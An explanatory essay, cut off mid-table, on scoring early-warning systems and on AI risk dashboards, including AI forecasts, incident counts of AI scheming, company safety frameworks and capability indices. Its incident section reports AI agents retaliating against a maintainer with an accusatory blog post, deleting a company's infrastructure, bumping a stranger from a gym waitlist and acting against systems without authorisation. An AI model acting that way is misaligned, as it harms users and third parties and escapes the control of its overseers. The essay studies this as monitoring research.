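# Can indicator dashboards give early warning of an AI catastrophe?

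## How an early-warning system works and how it is scored

An early-warning system monitors indicators, estimates the risk of a harmful event and alerts people who could act before it happens. An indicator is something people measure regularly because they expect it to change before the event, such as rainfall before a drought or food prices before a famine. Weather services run the most familiar systems. *Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action?*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, dates the first attempts to build such systems for war to the 1970s and 1980s and credits them with "variable success". The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia brought new money and new expert groups in the 1990s, according to *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022). After the attacks of 11 September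 2001, the United States and European governments moved resources to counter-terrorism, and the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s caught many governments unprepared.

State-failure models estimate which countries are likely to fall into civil war or lose a working government. Conflict forecasting systems estimate where political violence will break out or get worse. Researchers at Uppsala run one such system, VIEWS, which forecasts one to 36 months ahead. Famine systems warn of sudden and substantial rises in acute food insecurity, of which famine is the extreme form (Vos, Husain and colleagues, *Food Crisis Risk Monitoring*). All these events have happened often enough for outsiders to compare the warnings with what followed.

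Research groups now publish similar displays for artificial intelligence. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard (a regularly updated display of indicators or risk estimates) whose headline figure is the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event with AI as its proximate cause that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's expert panel used a slightly different definition in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which requires deaths within five years to exceed a tenth of the population alive at the start of that period. The panel also forecast a far smaller "major harm event", with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a system that anticipates the small event well could be useless for the large one. No AI catastrophe has happened, so AI monitoring has no record of its own to check,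 whereas the older systems do.

### From indicator to action

In an early-warning system, someone reads the indicators, and a model or an analyst uses the readings to estimate a risk, such as a 5% chance of civil war within a year. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Someone with authority receives the alarm, and someone with the means to respond acts on it.

Slow-changing indicators, such as poverty or inequality between groups, help to show where trouble is likely, while sudden events, such as an incendiary speech or a week of heavy rain, help to show when it might start. Most of the eleven systems that Sweijs and Teer examined rely mainly on slow-changing indicators, because modellers still find it hard to include sudden events in their models. The data for these indicators are often published only once a year. The European Union's system, for instance, combines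 political, security, social, economic, geographic and demographic data into a risk assessment that looks up to four years ahead, which experts then refine.

The later links involve people more than data. In the process that Sweijs and Teer recommend, an analyst writes a short brief in a fixed format as soon as a reading crosses the threshold. A source whom the decision-makers find credible delivers it. The decision-makers debate it, possibly using agreed criteria and a menu of interventions, and responders on the ground carry out the plan. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Early warning system*, divides a warning system into knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond, and cautions that failure in one component can make the whole system fail. If each of five links works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the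 whole chain works only 59% of the time. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) counts a system as effective only when people act on its warnings.

A warning must also leave people time to act. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the event. Response time is the time needed to check the alarm, decide what to do and do it. Even an accurate alarm helps with a given response only if the lead time is longer than the response time. A United Nations pilot scheme in Bangladesh forecasts floods about twelve days ahead, which may be enough to move people and hand out cash but not to build an embankment. Forecasting further ahead allows slower and more thorough responses, but Sweijs and Teer note that forecasts tend to become less accurate as the horizon lengthens.

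### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a system, an evaluator compares its alarms with what happened. For a yes-or-no alarm there are only four possible outcomes, and they fit in a two-by-two table. A famous early case comes from the US Army sergeant John Finley, who in March 1884 began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives his counts:

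| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No alarm** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Four measures follow from the table, and most of the confusion about warning systems comes from mixing them up.

- The base rate is how often the event happens before anyone looks at an indicator: 51 of 2,803 cases, or 1.8%.
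- Recall is the share of real events that an alarm preceded: 28 of 51, or 55%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that the event followed: 28 of 100, or 28%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the event in which the system raised an alarm anyway: 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.

Finley scored his forecasts by overall accuracy, the share that turned out correct. He reported 95.6% to 98.6% for the first three months, depending on time and district. A critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. When an event is rare, a forecaster who never warns anyone can score very well, because accuracy mostly measures how rare the event is.

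Meteorologists distinguish the false-alarm rate from the "false alarm ratio", the share of alarms that prove false, which is one minus precision. For Finley's forecasts, the rate is 2.6% and the ratio is 72%. Some papers, including Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), call the ratio the "false alarm rate". A claim that a system has a low false-alarm rate is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the denominator is all alarms or all non-events.

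### An illustrative year in 160 countries

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a system watches 160 countries for the onset of civil war, meaning the start of a new war as opposed to the continuation of an old one. In a given year 2% of the countries have an onset. The system is right 80% of the time about both kinds of country: it raises an alarm for 80% of those heading for war and stays silent for 80% of the rest. The expected counts are:

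| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 2.6 | 31.4 | 33.9 |
| **No alarm** | 0.6 | 125.4 | 126.1 |
| **Total** | 3.2 | 156.8 | 160 |

The system catches about 2.6 of the 3.2 onsets and raises about 31 false alarms. Its precision is 2.6 divided by 33.9, or about 7.5%. The chance of war in a country that triggers an alarm is therefore less than a tenth of the 80% that a minister may well assume after hearing that the system is "80% accurate". Precision is this low even when the system works as intended, because it wrongly flags 20% of peaceful countries, and these far outnumber the countries where war begins.

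The alarm is still informative. Before the system runs, each country's estimated risk is 2%. Afterwards, the risk is 7.5% for the 34 flagged countries and about 0.5% for the other 126, a fifteenfold difference.

### What the AUC measures

Most models produce a score for each country, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. For a forecasting model, researchers most often quote the area under this curve (AUC).

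Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* explains the AUC through medical diagnosis. It is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. For an early-warning system, it is the probability that a randomly chosen country with an onset is ranked as more at risk than a randomly chosen country without one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

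The definition compares one event case with one non-event case, so the AUC does not depend on the number of non-event cases and does not measure precision. The illustrative system has an AUC of 0.8, with ties counted as half. If half of the 160 countries had an onset each year and the system were unchanged, the AUC would still be 0.8, but there would be 64 hits and 16 false alarms, and precision would rise from 7.5% to 80%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the denominator of the false-alarm rate. When non-events are very numerous, even a large number of false alarms is a small fraction of them. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AUC of 0.9 can occur with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.1.

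A common remedy is to report the area under a curve of precision against recall instead. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the widespread belief that this measure is better whenever events are rare. They prove that the AUC rises by the same amount whichever ranking mistake a modeller corrects, whereas the precision-recall area rises more for mistakes among the highest-scored cases. If a missed event does much more harm than a false alarm, the most valuable corrections are those that lift real events out of the low scores, so the precision-recall area rewards the wrong improvements. Catastrophe warning seems to be such a case. The AUC is therefore a fair measure of ranking skill, but it does not measure how credible an alarm is. For that, a user needs the precision at the threshold in use.

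### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives precision without the table. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 2% becomes 2 to 98, or 1 to 49:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the system raises an alarm when the event is coming than when it is not. In the example it is 80% ÷ 20% = 4. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 1:49, by 4 gives 4:49, which is a probability of 4/53, or 7.5%, as before. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the equivalent formula for precision and uses it to predict how a classifier's precision will change with the mix of cases. In his test, the predicted curve closely matched the one he measured after cutting the ratio of events to non-events from 1:1 to 1:10.

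The formula also shows that reducing false alarms improves precision more than raising recall does. Raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts the likelihood ratio only from 4 to 5, and precision to 9.3%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 10% lifts the ratio to 8 and precision to 14%. For an alarm to be right half the time, the ratio would have to reach 49. At 80% recall, that means a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%, so the system would have to be right about more than 98% of peaceful countries.

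### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth acting on

Low precision sounds like a verdict on a system. Whether it is one depends on what acting costs and what it saves. The cost-loss rule, long standard in the study of weather forecasts, says to act when

probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss ratio to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering a cry of "wolf" costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. Losing three sheep at $200 each would cost $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false without his being at fault. In their telling, the villagers had not done this calculation and gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

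The same sum rescues the 160-country system, at least for some purposes. Suppose that an onset in an unprepared country costs 100 units, that preventive action costs 5 units per country, and that the action works completely:

| Policy | Cost of acting | Loss from onsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| Act in every country | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Act on alarms | 170 | 64 | 234 |

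Following alarms that are wrong more than nine times in ten can be the cheapest policy by a wide margin. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives two general conditions for when alarms are worth following. Following them beats never acting if precision exceeds the cost-loss ratio r, or equivalently if the likelihood ratio exceeds (r ÷ (1 − r)) × ((1 − s) ÷ s), where s is the base rate. The second condition ensures that following them also beats acting everywhere. The illustrative system meets both conditions when the cost of acting is between about 0.5% and 7.5% of the loss avoided. Below that range it is cheaper to protect every country, and above it to protect none.

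The ratio depends on how much loss the preventive action avoids. If the action averted only half of the damage, the ratio in the example would double to 10%, and following the alarms would cost more than doing nothing. A warning system can therefore lose its value because the available responses are weak, even if its forecasts don't change. The loss from an AI catastrophe is so large that cheap and effective precautions are worth taking even when its probability is very small. The rule is much less helpful for an expensive step such as halting development, because that decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from past frequencies.

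Stephenson also finds that as an event becomes vanishingly rare, alarms can reduce the expected loss only if the system issues them much less often than the event occurs. His argument assumes that the loss has an upper bound, so the cost-loss ratio cannot keep shrinking along with the base rate, and that forecasting skill fades for the most extreme events, as it typically does. But a government may care more about losses in the worst years than about the average loss. In Stephenson's example, with a base rate of 1 in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 1 in 10, the average total loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, while the loss at the 99th percentile is lowest at 23%. A government trying to avoid ruin should therefore accept nearly three times the false-alarm rate that would minimise its average loss.

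All of this assumes that people respond to every alarm. Roulston and Smith instead let the response rate fall as warnings become less selective. In their simplest version, the response rate equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. When acting costs little relative to the potential loss, the best threshold is about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio and close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. They chose this relationship for convenience and acknowledge that the real one is poorly understood. When events are rare and users have little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are seldom possible for rare events.

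## What AI risk dashboards track today

Current AI risk monitoring falls into four main kinds. They differ in the information they use, how people or software process it, and the figure they produce.

| Kind | Input | Processing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | News, research and other sources | AI models or human experts estimate probabilities, and the organisers take the median | Probability of a catastrophe by a given date |
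| Incident counts | Social media posts or news articles | Software screens, scores and groups the reports | Number of incidents per month |
| Company risk indicators | Tests of a company's own models and safeguards | The company compares the results with its thresholds | A decision about safeguards or release |
| Capability indices | Scores on many AI tests | Researchers combine the scores statistically | One number per model |

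### Forecasts by AI models and by experts

AI models make all of the forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted median of four models' forecasts.

The panel's four models are the highest-scoring eligible models on a public capability index, with at most one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Two companies trained all four, and taking the median can't remove an error that all four share.

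The Forecasting Research Institute collected the first published forecasts on 10 September 2026. Its panel of human experts had answered similar questions in May and June:

| Event and forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
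| Any catastrophe, experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The AI models' forecasts imply that the risk will grow quickly. If the risk over the first 12 months is 0.01%, the remaining 0.46 percentage points fall in the roughly three years left until the end of 2030. That averages about 0.14 points a year, roughly fourteen times the risk in the first year.

Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's. The headline median also depends on which models are on the panel. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed. The panel changes whenever a better model enters the index, so anyone who tracks the median over time also needs the individual forecasts, which AIRO publishes.

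The human experts put the 2050 risk at a third of AIRO's figure, and it is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. In favour of the AI models, the institute cites ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill, on which a model caught up with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) in July 2026. That skill may carry over to questions about catastrophe in 2050, but ForecastBench can't establish that it does, because it can only score questions whose answers are already known.

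Automated forecasts have a clearer advantage in speed. In the expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It is debatable whether this export-control order counts as restricting an initial public release, but it was clearly relevant. A weekly forecast could take it into account, but the experts had already answered.

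Besides the headline event, AIRO's models forecast AI-enabled human disempowerment and the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI systems, over periods from six months to the end of the century. For the cumulative harms, each severity level combines deaths with other damage. At one level, 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in losses, or $2.2 million per death. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $220 billion in losses would therefore reach that level, so a forecast at that level is not a forecast of 100,000 deaths.

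The conditional forecasts come closest to linking an indicator to a risk. Each model first predicts the top score on the capability index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risks again, this time given faster or slower progress than it predicted. With the score set at the 75th percentile of each model's own predictions, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The same increase would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

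Human experts have reacted much more strongly to specific capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a working paper the institute released in July 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase isn't directly comparable with AIRO's factor of 1.42, because the harms differ and the assumed capabilities were a bigger step than six months of slightly faster progress. Still, it suggests that a test of one dangerous skill may be more informative about a particular harm than an overall capability score.

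### Counting incidents

The best-known incident count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. Behaviour counts as "scheming-related" if it could be a precursor to scheming, so misaligned behaviour counts even if the system doesn't conceal it.

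The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI together with either a scheming-related term or an expression of shock or fear. Posts also had to contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, because the researchers wanted transcripts rather than opinions. The search returned 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, reduced these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

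A claim with no evidence scores 2. A post with a screenshot that could easily show an ordinary error scores 3. From 5 upwards the post counts:

| Score | What the post must show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
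| 7 | Verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, with multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The scale combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a disturbing event with a poor screenshot can score lower than a trivial one with a full transcript. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off, since 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5 and a cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

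To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus. That is a good result for a sample that deliberately included examples of each behaviour. In the real data, fewer than one post in 200 reached a score of 5. If the model gave that score to just one in 400 of the posts that didn't deserve it, about 450 of the 895 posts that reached it would be false alarms. A sample of 52 is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

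The only incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own. The agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Other incidents did more damage. One coding agent deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that incompetence could explain the most harmful cases at least as well as scheming.

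They found no case of a model deliberately underperforming or pretending to be better aligned than it was, which they attribute to both behaviours being specific to tests and training. More generally, the method misses successful deception because it depends on a user noticing what the system did.

### Why the count rose

Incidents increased from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number that mentioned AI and a negative reaction, which rose by a factor of 1.3. More people complaining about AI on X therefore can't account for the whole increase. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 also nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%, which accounts for the rest.

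The comparison does not adjust for how much people used AI agents. Several new agent products came out during those five months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If agents misbehave in a fixed share of tasks and the number of tasks grows fivefold, incidents would also grow fivefold, while general talk about scheming might grow much less. Researchers would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but did not to tell whether the models had become worse. The Observatory does not have that figure, and its researchers say their data cannot reliably track changes in the models' propensity to scheme.

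Reporting habits could matter just as much. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases. Developers who have read about scheming agents are more likely to recognise an odd episode, take a clear screenshot and post it. That would raise the share of posts that score 5 or more even if the agents behaved as before.

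The later figures make it harder to read the series as a measure of model behaviour. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and many headlines reported a near doubling. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March and a rate of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August. June's total works out at 5.3 a day, about half the March rate, so the July rise mostly brought the count back to its March level.

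It seems unlikely that agents became half as prone to misbehave between March and June and then got worse again. A change in how much attention people paid is at least as plausible. In July, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and OpenAI disclosed a case in which an AI model acted against real systems without authorisation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses it alongside similar cases from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and places them at the third of five warning levels. Such news could prompt users to post episodes they would otherwise have ignored. A simple first test would be to compare the daily counts just before and after the disclosure.

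More worryingly, Eastern Eye reports that a growing proportion of incidents in the July release fell into the higher severity classes, though most still caused no significant harm. Growth in use alone would raise the number of severe cases but not their share. The share could still rise because users give agents wider permissions, or because people prefer to post dramatic cases.

The Observatory adds to the confusion by now calling these cases "loss of control incidents", although its definition still requires only clear evidence of scheming-related behaviour. In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. People could still constrain that agent or switch it off, but a minister who reads about 1,664 losses of control this year is likely to imagine something more serious.

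### Counts based on news and company records

Older incident monitors start from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one that listed about 18,100 AI incidents and hazards by October 2026. It also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, which helps correct for media attention, and that percentage has declined.

Monitors differ widely in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry that covers the Observatory's entire July total. An earlier OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), also covers several kinds of misbehaviour, from deleted emails to deceived users. Adding or comparing totals from different monitors therefore makes little sense.

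The number of new entries in the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database depends partly on how much its editors search. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, some of which came from working through older news. In the preceding quarter, the editors ran concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news for incidents they had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). A rise in entries after such a search reflects the extra searching. The editors acknowledge this and describe the database as containing a fraction of the incidents that occur. Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the same entries into five classification schemes, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with expert reviewers. Better classification makes the entries easier to analyse but cannot add incidents that the database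 never received.

AI companies have far more data than any of these monitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. The companies may use a broader definition than the Observatory, so the two counts are hard to compare. Companies also know how many tasks their models performed, which is the missing denominator. If they published incidents per million agent tasks, using a stable definition, they would remove most of the uncertainty about the Observatory's trend.

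### Companies' own risk indicators

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria call for key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold.

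In a hypothetical framework, the risk indicator might be the share of steps in making a dangerous virus that a novice can complete with a model's help. The control indicator might be the share of attempts to get such help that the safeguards block. The framework could require the safeguards to block 99.9% of attempts once novices can complete half the steps. An outsider could track both numbers and see how close the company was getting to the limit it had set.

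The published frameworks mostly fall well short of this. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes the indicators. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that category would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such score of the four categories. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

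Stelling and colleagues graded the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a company may use precise thresholds internally that it does not publish. Those thresholds would help the company make decisions but would not help an outside dashboard. Some frameworks may also have improved since December 2025, although some earlier revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

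Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their indicators can stay flat while the risk from every company's models rises.

### Capability indices

Outsiders have one regularly updated number that does not depend on the companies' definitions, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The index avoids this problem by estimating the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability together, so it can place a model tested only on newer, harder benchmarks on the same scale as an older model.

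The speed of improvement is a more useful signal than the level. *Capability Threshold Model*, a wiki page that draws on Epoch's data, reports that the best models' annual gain nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points to about 15. Such an acceleration leaves less time to prepare for whatever capability comes next. In September 2026, the median forecast from AIRO's four models was a top score of 176 by 10 March 2027.

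However, the points don't measure how much harm a model could do. A model could gain ten points by getting better at mathematics and coding while its ability to help someone make a weapon hardly changed, or the reverse. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a more concrete measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, but this too describes general ability. A general capability index therefore resembles the slow-changing indicators in conflict forecasting and gives little idea of when a catastrophe might happen.

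### Which indicators could move before harm

Capability indices and companies' risk indicators can change before anyone is harmed, because a model must be able to do something dangerous before it does it. Company indicators could be the better warning, since they can measure both the dangerous ability itself and the strength of the safeguards, but they are currently harder for outsiders to use because of the lack of published numbers. A capability index is public and early, but it rises with progress of every kind, so it can't show whether a year's progress was dangerous.

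Forecasts can also change early, although they contain no measurements. Forecasters update them on new information, much of which comes from the other three kinds of monitoring. AIRO's models search the web, where they can find news about the Observatory's latest count, and the Epoch index determines which models are on the panel. If the incident count, the OECD's monitor and AIRO all rise in the same month, the same piece of news may have caused all three increases, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

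Incident counts record harms that have already happened, such as deleted files and deceived users, so they come too late to warn of those harms. They could still warn of larger ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare them with near-miss reports in aviation, which reveal weaknesses before a crash. The comparison works best where small and large accidents share a cause. For example, an agent that ignores instructions and deletes a database might, with wider access, do the same to a power grid's control system. The comparison works poorly when a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, because there may be no small public accidents beforehand, or when a model hides its actions so well that users have nothing to post. Monitors based on news pick up incidents even later, because a journalist must first find the harm worth reporting.

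## Choosing indicators, and how they stop working

An indicator that changes before a harm is useful only if the change is related to the harm. Researchers who forecast political crises can check that connection against decades of real events. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), has made one of the most thorough attempts to do so.

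The group began in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force, at the request of Vice President Al Gore. Its 1995 model had three indicators: democracy, openness to trade and infant mortality. A third round of findings followed in *State Failure Task Force Report* (Goldstone, Gurr and colleagues, 2000). In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001), King and Zeng concluded that the task force had exaggerated its forecasting performance. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues reported that a new model with four indicators could distinguish countries heading for a crisis from those that would stay stable, two years ahead and with "over 80% accuracy".

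### The events and the comparison cases

The researchers looked for crises between 1955 and 2003 in every country with more than 500,000 people. They counted three kinds of event:

- civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year
- "adverse regime changes", mostly sharp moves from democracy towards dictatorship, but also collapses of central authority such as Somalia's
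- genocides and politicides, which are campaigns to destroy a communal group or a political opposition

One crisis often leads to another, so the researchers merged events in the same country if they overlapped or came less than five years apart. A coup that led to a civil war and then to a genocide counted as one episode, and the model only had to predict its onset. This left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a base rate of 1.9%. The researchers also needed data from two years before each onset, which ruled out newly independent countries and the earliest cases and left 117 onsets.

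Because there were so few events, the researchers used the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases. For each onset, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region and year. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa fell into crisis in 1969, for example, its controls were three countries in the region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971. The researchers then compared conditions in all four countries in 1967. Without this matching, a model could have scored well just by predicting more crises in Africa than in Europe. The 117 onsets gave 351 controls, and the researchers drew the controls three times to check that the results did not depend on which countries were chosen.

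Matching excluded some of the hardest cases to classify. For example, a country that narrowly avoided a crisis in 1969 but had one in 1970 could not serve as a control.

### From dozens of candidates to four indicators

The task force tested a large number of variables from the academic literature and from experts' suggestions. Many of these have a statistically significant association with civil conflict, but the task force kept a variable only if adding it made the model noticeably better at telling the onsets from the controls.

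Most candidates failed. A partial list of the rejects has 38 entries, including income per head, economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, the share of young people, corruption and mountainous terrain. Openness to trade, one of the three indicators in the task force's own 1995 model, is on the list too. Four indicators survived:

| Indicator | Comparison | Odds of a crisis multiply by | 95% confidence interval |
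|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, against fewer | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
| State-led discrimination | Severe discrimination against a minority, against none that severe | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

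The top row means that if a full autocracy has a 1% risk, or odds of 1 to 99, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism has odds of about 37 to 99, or a 27% risk. "Factionalism" here means polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs that pursue narrow interests, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The intervals are wide because there was little data. Only 11 of the 117 onsets, for example, happened in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict.

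The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism includes low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model might partly be using existing violence to predict more violence. That would be a serious flaw in a warning system, because the indicator would change only after violence had started. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which suggests that it reflected something other than existing unrest.

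The researchers had expected to need one or more complicated models, but neural networks did not predict substantially better than a simple regression using four indicators. On the same data, the four indicators classified about 82% of cases correctly, compared with about 71% for a rival set of variables from a well-known theory of civil war.

### What "over 80% accuracy" meant

The model gives each country a risk score, and a country counts as heading for a crisis if its score is above a chosen threshold. Goldstone and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would misclassify the same percentage of onsets as of stable controls. In their main results, it correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls. In the terms used for Finley's tornado forecasts, recall was about 80% and the false-alarm rate about 18%.

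Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, describes a model's accuracy as the average of two percentages, the share of crises it catches and the share of stable countries it correctly clears. A model that catches 65% of the crises and clears 75% of the stable countries has an accuracy of 70%. This is a much better measure than Finley's, because a forecaster who never gave a warning would score only 50%. However, it doesn't measure precision, the share of warnings that are followed by a crisis.

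To test the model on later events, the researchers imagined an analyst at the end of 1994. She estimates the model from data up to that year, ranks every eligible country by its risk for 1995, and sees what happens. She then adds the new data and repeats the exercise for each year up to 2004. Counting the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms gives this table:

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
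| **Riskiest fifth** | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| **Other countries** | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| **Total** | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

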